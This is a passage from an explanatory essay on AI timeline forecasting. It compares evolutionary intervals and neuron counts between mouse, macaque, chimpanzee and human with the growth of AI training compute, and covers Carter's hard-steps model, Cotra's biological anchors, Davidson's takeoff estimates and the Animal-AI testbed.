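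Better brains also use more energy and often take longer to mature, so an animal can be cleverer than its rivals and still leave fewer offspring. Shulman and Bostrom add that very dangerous surroundings make learning less valuable, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to use what it learns. A small mammal with many predators may leave more offspring by breeding early than by being more intelligent. Its lineage could then go tens of millions of years without much gain in intelligence, even if a few mutations would be enough to produce a better brain.

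Energy is probably the most important of these constraints when comparing mouse and monkey. Herculano-Houzel's work on brain metabolism suggests that each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in different mammals. If so, a macaque's brain needs about 90 times as much energy as a mouse's. A lineage can grow such a brain only if its members can reliably find the extra food, which may require a larger body, a richer diet or a different habitat. Some of the interval between the two animals may measure how long it took for such a way of life to become available. AI developers also have to pay for larger systems, but a company can double its computing power by raising money, without any comparable biological change.

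Competitors can also slow the evolution of brains. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the universe looks empty of civilisations, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) notes that brains have grown fairly steadily relative to bodies in both mammals and birds since the mass extinction that removed the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. If mammals already had mouse-like brains 220 million years ago, about 150 million years passed without a monkey before that extinction, which an asteroid most likely caused. Part of the gap between mouse and monkey was spent waiting for the extinction, so it doesn't measure how hard a monkey's brain is to design.

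What selection favors can also change over time, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues it did on the human line. An interval may then be short because selection strongly favored the relevant trait, or long because it weakly favored something else.

Shulman and Bostrom's neuron totals seem to show a far bigger difference in search effort than the table above. They start from 10¹⁹ insects alive today, assume each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. That makes about 10²⁵ neurons in the world at once. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million humans, with under 100 billion neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons. Animals as a whole therefore had more than 10 million times as many neurons as humans.

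That ratio is a much less fair comparison between evolutionary intervals, because it compares the whole animal kingdom with one species. Nearly all of the 10²⁵ neurons belong to insects, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, so primates could not inherit any improvement in an insect's brain. Insects were also about as numerous in the last 6 million years as in the tens of millions of years before. A count that includes them for the earlier interval should also include them for the later one, which removes most of the difference per year.

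Shulman and Bostrom wanted the total for another purpose, to put an upper limit on the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution, in a run lasting one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. (Their least demanding model of a neuron seems to give 10³⁴ rather than 10³¹, which makes the task harder.) They thought engineers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out the waste, but they couldn't say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Anyone who wants to convert evolutionary time into search effort *for intelligence* has to settle the same question with the same lack of evidence.

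A more modest use of the evolutionary record is to set an upper bound on the search effort engineers need. If evolution achieved something with a known amount of blind trial and error, engineers, who can plan and use theory, should need no more. Shulman uses evolution this way in his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* He allows that engineers' advantage over evolution may vary from problem to problem. Human beings have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never produced. If the advantage varies, no single speed-up factor applies to every problem, but the upper bound still holds. The bound could be too low, however, if Earth's history was one lucky attempt among a vast number of failures on other planets, because the search effort would then have to include those failures.

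### Only the successes have historians

Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate by echoes. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would most likely live on a planet without it. Earth has it, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from a planet where it did, whether that happened on half of all planets with life or on one in a trillion.

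The physicist Brandon Carter built a theory on this asymmetry in 1983. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts that he started from a coincidence between two timescales. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. These numbers could have been very different from each other, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. If intelligence normally evolved in far less than the Sun's lifetime, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it normally takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do mostly produce it after a large part of their habitable period has passed. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that human evolution had passed through one or two hard steps, which are changes whose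 expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable.

Hanson worked out what this implies for durations, using the example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dials, with ten numbers on each dial. Most people who try will run out of time. The table shows the average time each lock takes in the rare attempts that succeed.

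| Lock | Expected time with no limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The other three each take about a quarter of an hour or a little less, although one of them is 100 times as hard as another. Someone who saw only the times from a successful attempt could identify the easy locks but couldn't rank the hard ones by difficulty. With these locks, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the last lock were 100 times harder, about one in a million would succeed, but the average times in the successful attempts would barely change.

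Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) set out the mathematics in *The Great Filter*, a conference paper with the same main title as Hanson's essay. Suppose that step *i* has a constant chance *f*ᵢ of happening each year once the step before it is complete. The probability that it happens within a time *t* is 1 − exp(−*f*ᵢ*t*). For a hard step, whose expected wait of 1/*f*ᵢ is much longer than *t*, this is almost exactly *f*ᵢ*t*, so the step is about equally likely to happen in any year of the available time.

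For *n* hard steps in a row, the probability of any particular set of durations is proportional to *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ. Because the durations don't appear in that product, every way of fitting the steps into a window of length *T* is equally likely. Making one step a thousand times harder makes success a thousand times rarer, but it doesn't change how the durations are distributed among the successes. The *n* steps cut the window into *n* + 1 pieces, counting the time left over at the end, and each piece averages *T*/(*n* + 1) in length.

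The locks roughly bear this out. The two easy ones use about 0.085 hours, which leaves 0.915 hours for three hard locks and the remainder. A quarter of that is 0.23 hours. (The three-dial lock comes in a little lower because an expected time of one hour is only just too long for a one-hour window.)

These are averages, and actual durations vary widely. Hanson found a standard deviation of at least 76 percent of the mean, so one hard step can easily take three times as long as another by chance alone. Brooks's rule, that what took evolution longest was hardest, can therefore work only for easy steps. Wilman and colleagues remark that this technical side of Hanson's work has been overlooked as the idea of a Great Filter has become better known.

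### Counting the hard steps near humans

The model constrains the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. The Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life in roughly another 1.1 billion. In the model, *n* hard steps divide this total of 5.5 billion years into *n* + 1 pieces. If the time remaining is about as long as an average piece, then 5.5/(*n* + 1) = 1.1, which gives four hard steps.

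That estimate is loose because it depends on a single leftover interval. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier results of four steps and of five to six, and an analysis in which up to 12 still fit within a 95 percent confidence interval. The chance that the last of *n* hard steps falls within the first 80 percent of the window is 0.8 to the power *n*. For seven steps, the number Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson, that chance is 21 percent, and for 12 it is 7 percent. If there were dozens of hard steps, humans would have been very unlikely to appear as early as they did.

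The recent past has little room for hard steps. Seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years would be about 690 million years apart on average, but the mouse and human lineages split only 83 to 90 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Hanson allows at most one in the last hundred million years, a period that includes the split from mice.

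If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced humans, the other six could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the last 6 million years is under 1 percent. For the last 90 million years, it is about 12 percent. The limit of one hard step is therefore very firm for the interval between chimpanzee and human and reasonably firm for the interval between mouse and human.

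It seems doubtful that even one hard step has occurred since the chimpanzee split. If a hard step had started from a chimpanzee-like ancestor, success should typically have taken hundreds of millions of years, since more than a billion were available. It took only 6 or 7 million, and under the model fewer than one success in a hundred would come that quickly.

But that calculation counts from the chimpanzee split, which is the wrong starting point if other animals could also have taken the step. Every species has a closest living relative, and counting from the split with that relative tends to make the last interval look short. Large-brained apes are older than the chimpanzee split, and clever mammals and birds in general are much older. If any of them might have evolved to build computers, the wait began tens or even hundreds of millions of years earlier, which makes it more plausible that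 the step was hard.

The cleverness of other animals is useful evidence because observers could have evolved on a planet without it. Shulman and Bostrom return to Moravec's example of the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us was a worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and note that octopuses have memory, communicate visually and use tools. The crow family separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, which separated from the human line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Such abilities evolved several times, so evolving a clever animal's brain from a worm's nervous system can't have taken an astronomical amount of luck.

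This inference is better than any drawn from dates, though it has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the unlikely step. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thinking. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess but is of little use for anything else. Only the human line has reached human-level intelligence, so we have no second example of the last stretch to learn from.

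Shulman concluded from the shortage of recent hard steps that there might be "little warning from chimp- or mouse-level AI before human-level AI". Some of the early hard steps, such as the evolution of multicellular bodies, don't matter to engineers who already have computers. Others may have left no visible trace, and Shulman's example is a nervous system design that happens to scale up well. Engineers who had built a mouse-level AI would presumably have found such a design already, and might mostly need to make it bigger.

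Shulman needs the "perhaps" that comes just before those words. In this model, a step is easy if evolution would usually complete it within a few billion years, so an easy step could still require 50 million years and trillions of animals. If there are no hard steps between mouse and human, engineers don't need astronomical luck, but the remaining work could take them a month or thirty years. Shulman's conclusion also assumes that AI reaches something like the full abilities of a mouse before it reaches human level at anything important, and language models took a different route.

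### Whether any step was hard

Researchers still use and dispute Carter's model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (May 2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks of this kind. These are close to Carter's original candidates, the genetic code and a final "breakthrough in cerebral development". *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies Carter's reasoning to the origin of life, and treats life's early appearance as potentially "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

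Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made the most thorough case for hard steps. Earlier work had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, whereas they fixed the list at up to four transitions (the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and used the dates to estimate the expected waiting time for each. To assume little at the start, they gave equal weight to every factor of ten between a few minutes and 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for the fact that no one is around to observe the cases where a transition never happened.

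The dates set a rough lower limit on a transition's expected time, but no upper limit. A transition that took a billion years almost certainly doesn't have an expected time of a hundred million years or less. But an expected time of a trillion years or more fits the dates about as well as one of ten billion. In the version with the origin of life, nucleated cells and intelligence, over 99 percent of the probability went to expected times that gave Earth less than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligent life.

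That figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, because the dates can't distinguish a long waiting time from an extremely long one. If those assumptions had ruled out waits much above 40 billion years, the same version would have given a 10 percent probability that intelligent life had a better than one-in-ten chance of arising. They consider such a limit unrealistically strict. They also acknowledge that the result would not hold under the self-indication assumption, a rival rule of reasoning that favours theories in which more observers exist.

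The geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. Earth scientists can give several reasons why the arrival of humans should have been greatly delayed, though Carter had said it was hard to think of one. The best known is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so it has suited humans for the last 9 percent of Earth's history. On this view, humans came late because the planet took a long time to become habitable for them, and once it was, they evolved about as soon as one would expect.

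Mills and his colleagues also doubt that an event was improbable just because it appears to have happened once, since a second case may have died out without leaving a recognisable trace. Plants and algae got their light-harvesting organs when an ancestral cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had done much the same thing independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three such species of amoeba, and if these had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

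The first success can also block later ones by taking over territory and resources. The reassessment applies this to human intelligence, which may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives before our species drove the others out. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove out the Neanderthals. The paper presents all this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

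Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the point about oxygen. They ran a version in which vertebrates could not reach land until oxygen levels had risen, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates were on land. The short waits that followed made fast rates more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability still fell on rates that gave intelligent life less than one chance in a trillion. This result shows that late oxygen doesn't rule out hard steps, but it gives little reason to believe in them, because the calculation used the same very generous range of possible waiting times.

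Oxygen can't explain the intervals between mouse, monkey and human, because its level was close to today's throughout. If Mills and his colleagues are right, ordinary evolution produced those intervals without any improbable step, but their lengths still reflect food supplies, population sizes and a mass extinction as well as the difficulty of building a better brain. If Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues are right, one of the intervals may contain a step of almost any difficulty, and its length wouldn't show which interval it was. A second lineage that had reached human-level intelligence on its own would settle which view is right, but better dates would not. The Neanderthals were too closely related to us to provide much evidence.

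## Measuring the gaps in neurons and computing power

Nobody knows how much of evolution's search effort went into intelligence, but researchers can count the neurons in the brains that resulted. A macaque has about 90 times as many as a mouse. AI developers know roughly how fast their systems are growing, so another way to convert an evolutionary gap into years is to calculate how long AI would take to grow by the same factor as the brain did.

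Moravec did this with the speed of computers, after estimating the computing power of brains from that of the retina. Forecasters in the 2020s use the compute used to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the long process of adjusting these parameters with examples.

### From neurons to years

For the gap between mouse and macaque, the calculation goes like this:

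1. Divide the neuron counts. The macaque's 6.4 billion is 90 times the mouse's 71 million.
2. Assume that AI at macaque level needs 90 times as many parameters as AI at mouse level. Parameters do a job somewhat like that of synapses, the connections between neurons, so this also assumes that neurons in both animals have about the same number of synapses.
3. Convert size into training compute. A network with 90 times the parameters needs about 90 times as many operations to process one example. Larger networks also need more examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to size, training takes 90 × 90, or about 8,100, times as much compute. (Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after a language model that Google's DeepMind laboratory trained in 2022.)
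4. Look up how fast training compute is growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, figures from the research group Epoch AI show the compute in the largest training runs growing 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms make each operation go 3.0 times as far each year. Together they raise "effective compute" about 10.7-fold a year.
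5. Work out how many years of that growth add up to a factor of 8,100. The answer is ln(8,100)/ln(10.7), or 3.8 years.

If the brain grew by a factor *r* and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes 2 ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years. The table gives the results for each gap, along with two variations, one that leaves out algorithmic progress and one that assumes compute grows in proportion to brain size instead of its square.

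| Gap | Neuron ratio | Increase in training compute | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Years without better algorithms | Years if compute grows linearly with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to macaque | 90 | 8,100 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Macaque to human | 13 | 180 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.1 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Mouse to human | 1,200 | 1.5 million | 6.0 | 11 | 3.0 |

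(The last column includes algorithmic progress.)

The main results are close to those from Moravec's speed-up factor. Dividing the evolutionary intervals by 10 million put the monkey 6 years after the mouse and the human 2.5 years after the monkey. But that agreement comes from the choice of 10 million, so the ratio between the two gaps is a better comparison. On the dates used earlier, the interval between the mouse and macaque splits is about eight times as long as the time since the chimpanzee split. When the gaps are measured in neurons, AI takes only four times as long to cross the first as the second.

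As long as growth stays steady, that factor of four doesn't depend on the growth rate, or on whether compute rises with brain size or with its square, because both choices scale every row in the same proportion. Anyone who only wants to know how much faster the last stretch should go can therefore skip steps 3 to 5.

The linear version assumes that a bigger network doesn't need more examples. Animals seem closer to this than today's AI systems. A macaque lives perhaps ten times as long as a mouse, so it certainly doesn't get 90 times as much experience. If compute grew 90-fold for the bigger brain and another tenfold for the longer life, the first gap would take just under 3 years, about midway between the two versions. The squared version is the better default for forecasting AI, because the forecast depends on how much data AI systems need, and developers have found that bigger systems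 benefit from more data.

Counting synapses instead of neurons cuts the time between mouse and human from 6 years to just under 4. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives about 1 trillion synapses for the mouse and 100 trillion for the human, which makes the human brain 100 times as large instead of 1,200 times. Other estimates put the human number as high as 1,000 trillion, which would add about two years and bring the time back to nearly 6.

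### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the risks of AI. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then raised this to 10¹⁶ for the AI system because she assumed its design would be less efficient than the brain's.

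She then converted operations into parameters. Existing networks typically did between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they ran, and she expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. A model doing 10¹⁶ operations a second could therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters, a 10,000-fold range that is larger than the difference between a mouse's brain and a human's. She centred her estimate on about 300 trillion, slightly below her figure for the brain's synapses.

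Her formula for the training compute was:

*F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

*F* is the number of operations the model does per second of experience, *P* is its number of parameters, and *K* and α describe how training data grows with size. If *F* grows in proportion to *P*, then α = 1 gives the square rule from step 3 and α = 0 gives the linear rule.

The remaining term, *H*, is the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This can be about a second for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but it might be years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

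The horizon length cancels out of the gap calculation only if it is the same at both waypoints. Suppose people differ from mice partly because they can plan over much longer periods, and training that ability requires a horizon 1,000 times as long. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the longer horizon adds 2.9 years to the 6-year gap between mouse and human. A table based on brain size leaves this out.

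Cotra considered six "biological anchors" rather than brain size alone. Each is a guess at the training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. The medians and weights come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
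| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all six were much too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny roundworm. The result falls within the range of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ total operations calculated from Shulman and Bostrom's figures for rerunning the evolution of nervous systems.

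Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, and estimated an 8 percent chance that such a model would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

### Honeybees against image classifiers

Animals provided a test of Cotra's conversion between brains and AI systems. According to Karnofsky, a large AI model before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, making it somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. If the conversion was roughly right, the AI systems of the 2010s should have been about as capable as insects.

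Cotra judged that they were. For example, she compared a honeybee with DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, which used about as much computing power and seemed to her about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* questions this comparison: "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" The objection is fair, since the bee and the system have no task in common.

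*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by the Open Philanthropy intern guicost, compares bees and computers at sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples. guicost chose this task because researchers had already tested both on it.

The bees came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture, and then faced four pictures: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube at the picture matching the sample led to sugar solution. The bees trained for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, on samples identical to one of the four pictures. Then the researchers switched to samples that matched only by category, such as a landscape paired with a different landscape. The bees had not been trained to match categories, but they still landed on the right picture about 60 percent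 of the time, against 25 percent for guessing.

The computer's results came from an image classifier that Lee and colleagues built in 2019. After seeing one labelled example from each of five categories, it classified new pictures with 72.8 percent accuracy. By guicost's estimate, the bees' 60 percent on four choices was equivalent to about 55 percent on five. The pictures were similarly blurry for both, since the classifier's were 32 pixels across and the bees saw the equivalent of about 20 at that distance. Other classifiers reached about 90 percent on the same test, but guicost picked the weakest because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

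The classifier needed about 20 million operations per picture. Estimating the bee's figure took more guesswork. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. guicost assumed that these work at the same rate as human ones, counted only the third of the brain that handles learning and much of vision, and got 4 billion operations a second. guicost then allowed five seconds per decision, which gives 20 billion operations, 1,000 times as many as the classifier needed.

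The comparison is unfair to the bee in several ways, as guicost acknowledged. Engineers had optimised the classifier for this one task, while the same bee brain also has to fly and find its way home. The bees also needed far fewer practice problems than the classifier. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that a bee might know the right answer and fly somewhere else anyway. After correcting for such differences, Shah guessed that a transformative model would need about 20 times less compute than the human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. Another commenter objected that the study counted only the compute needed to use a trained classifier, when most of the compute goes into training.

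Putting the factor of 1,000 directly into Cotra's model moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2035. guicost advised moving it only to 2045 and took the result as mild support for the method, because estimates of a brain's computing power are uncertain by a factor of about 100.

"Mild" is about right. The bee's brain and the classifier differed by a factor of about 1,000, when they could have differed by a factor of a billion. But 1,000 is nearly the full ratio between the human and mouse neuron counts, so the comparison can't distinguish a mouse-sized AI system from a human-sized one. An error of this size matters less for the gap calculation. If brains are 1,000 times less efficient than AI at every waypoint, the error cancels out when one divides one brain by another, and the mouse-to-macaque gap still takes 3.8 years. The bee comparison can't establish when those 3.8 years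 begin.

### Does the brain's computing power tell engineers anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thought this approach worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) explains why through imaginary conversations with Moravec and later forecasters. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. The brain provides one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were quite unlike an engineer's.

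He compares computation to electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. "The problem is that the resource gets consumed differently", he writes, and he sees no reason why computation should be a better guide than electricity. He thinks people find the computing argument more persuasive only because they know less about how brains use computation than about how brains use energy.

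He was also confident that AI could match a person with less computation than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can take at most about 100 steps in a row. Brains make up for this by doing an enormous number of steps at once. A computer chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far less computation to solve that way.

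Karnofsky, who jointly ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that the anchors were meant mainly to set a rough upper limit. If a crude method would work with a given amount of compute, then by the time people can afford that much, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one. A different route to AI would bring the date forward, and the limit would still hold. He accepted the electricity comparison as a challenge, and said he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and if insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power consumption, which was roughly what had happened with computation.

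Yudkowsky also objected to the upper limit, arguing that it holds only if the crude method works at all. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving much soon after GPT-3, at something like the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky has turned out to be right on this point, since language models kept improving well past that level, largely through bigger training runs and gradual changes to the same basic design.

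Cotra's predicted date has still held up badly, and the reason partly vindicates Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten, her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, about 30 percent a year, and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other. For the largest models, the real figure was about 200 percent a year.

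So Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (Compute without better algorithms also happens to grow 3.6-fold a year, so the fifth column of the first table shows the gaps at the pace she expected.) GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and the middle of her range for a transformative model was around 10³⁵. Growing from the first figure to the second takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Algorithms are part of the second item on Yudkowsky's list, what people know about building minds. He expected that knowledge to matter through the discovery of some new approach, but it mattered through a steady trend that Cotra could have put into her spreadsheet if she had known the number.

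The choice of anchor mattered less. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, but training compute growing 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in under 13 years. Growth can't continue at that rate indefinitely, because the size of the economy eventually limits spending on training. While it does continue, an error in the growth rate affects the forecast more than a large error about brains.

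### Davidson's chimpanzee gap

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. He called this period the takeoff, although it ends at about human level, where many people say takeoff starts.

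The answer depends on how much more compute the second kind of AI needs. A lower-end estimate comes from comparing chimpanzees with humans. Suppose that a chimpanzee could not do 20 percent of human cognitive work even if evolution had shaped it for office jobs. Then doing 20 percent takes more ability than a chimpanzee has, and the remaining gap to human ability is no larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, takes about ten times the compute to train.

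Davidson thought even this might be an overestimate. Humans learn for only one to two times as long as chimpanzees, so evolution produced the human advantage with a brain three times as large and at most twice the experience, or three to six times the computation. An AI system given three times the data would have more to learn from.

He found a similar answer in differences between people. People with brains 10 percent larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average, and if that relationship held, tripling brain size would add about 60 points. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since no healthy adult's brain is three times the size of another's. The correlation may also exist partly because good nutrition and health improve both brain size and test scores.

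Davidson expected effective compute to grow between 5-fold and 100-fold a year during this period, as investment rose and AI began to help with AI research. At those rates, a tenfold gap would close in 6 to 17 months.

According to Astral Codex Ten, he spread his own forecast over one to nine orders of magnitude rather than adopting the tenfold figure, with the most weight around four, a factor of 10,000. His main reason was that the chimpanzee comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It might do the first 20 percent of human work because it is fast, runs without rest and is trained on a very wide range of text, and then make little progress on the rest for a long time. Similarly, most people in 1700 worked in farming, and machines have since taken over most of that work but are still far from doing all human work.

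With a factor of 10,000, the same growth rates give a takeoff of 2 to 6 years. Overall, Davidson estimated a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than 3 years, a 10 percent chance that it would last less than 3 months, and a 20 percent chance that it would last more than 10 years. He expected clearly superhuman AI to follow within another year.

The observed growth rate of 10.7-fold a year is near the lower end of his range. At that rate, crossing the chimpanzee gap takes about a year and crossing his preferred gap takes just under four. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that AI's abilities are uneven, and by 2023 that unevenness was much easier to observe than anything about chimpanzees.

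### Big brains, and equal computers with unequal abilities

Measuring brain size by weight gives implausible predictions about AI. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's more than five times. By weight, the calculation that puts human-level AI about a year after chimpanzee-level AI also puts elephant-level AI about a year after human-level AI. Elephants are clever, but nobody expects AI to reach human level before elephant level.

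Some measures rank humans above elephants. Dividing brain weight by body weight does, but it also puts a mouse about level with a person. Counting neurons helps with animals whose neurons are large and widely spaced, but an African elephant also has more neurons than a human. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, so a forecaster could count only those in the cerebral cortex. Each of these corrections may have a good biological reason. But if a forecaster keeps trying measures until humans rank first, that ranking isn't evidence for the chosen measure, because it was the basis for choosing it.

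The problem raised by elephants is less serious for the gaps between primates, whose brains follow a common rule relating size to neuron number. It is more serious for the gap between mouse and macaque, whose brains differ in layout as well as size, and that gap accounts for more than half of the 6 years between mouse and human. For the gap between chimpanzee and human, the main question is whether a human brain is more than an enlarged ape brain.

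AI systems of the same size also differ greatly. If algorithms improve 3.0-fold a year, a model trained today matches one trained two years ago with nine times as many operations. That factor is almost exactly the chimpanzee-to-human gap, and it requires no increase in the size of the computer. Step 4 treats this improvement as a smooth addition to the growth rate. But a developer who found two years' worth of improvements at once would cross the gap immediately, and the size of the training run would not show it.

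The size of an AI system can be measured in more than one way, including by its parameters (the values it learns) and by the operations it performs. Deep Blue, the chess computer, performed a vast number of operations with a modest number of parameters. Some language models have many parameters but use only a small part of them for each word. Such a model might match one animal's brain in parameters but a much smaller animal's in operations.

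A system's abilities also depend on what it has learned from. By parameter count, GPT-3 was less than a fifth the size of a mouse's brain, and the calculation in step 2 would have placed it just before the first waypoint. Yet Karnofsky compared its writing to a person talking without thinking very hard, which is far beyond any mouse, macaque or chimpanzee. GPT-3 could not, however, have navigated even a simple physical space.

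## How fast AI gained abilities that animals have

A system like GPT-3 can't be placed at a single point on a scale from mouse to monkey to human. Comparing AI's progress with evolution's timetable therefore requires looking at each ability separately and asking when AI first matched bees at tasks involving pictures, rats at mazes or monkeys at using their hands. Some of these dates are known. The most careful evidence comes from Animal-AI, a project that gives AI systems the puzzles psychologists give to animals.

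### Bees and ants

Computers could recognise objects in pictures well before anyone compared them with an insect. AlexNet made computers good at naming the objects in photographs in 2012, and by 2015 the best programs made fewer errors than a person on the standard set of pictures. guicost's comparison with honeybees used a classifier from 2019. The evidence for bee-level vision is therefore four years younger than the evidence for human-level vision, largely because hardly anyone had thought of racing a computer against a bee. (The 2019 classifier also had a harder job in one respect. It saw one labelled example of each category, whereas the photograph programs had seen about a thousand.)

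Insects also walk and find their way home. Genghis, a six-legged robot from Brooks's laboratory, climbed over obstacles in 1989. AntBot, a French robot from 2019, wandered outdoors and returned to its starting point without satellite positioning. It navigated by the polarisation of skylight, a method its builders deliberately copied from desert ants. Neither robot had to feed itself or avoid predators, which an ant does with the same brain it uses to navigate.

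### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 a group of AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers built a computer game based on a century of animal experiments. The player is a ball in a small walled arena (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*). It sees the arena from its own position and can roll forwards or backwards and turn. Food comes as coloured spheres. Both yellow and green food add points, but green food also ends the test. A player usually passes by collecting all the food it can get before time runs out.

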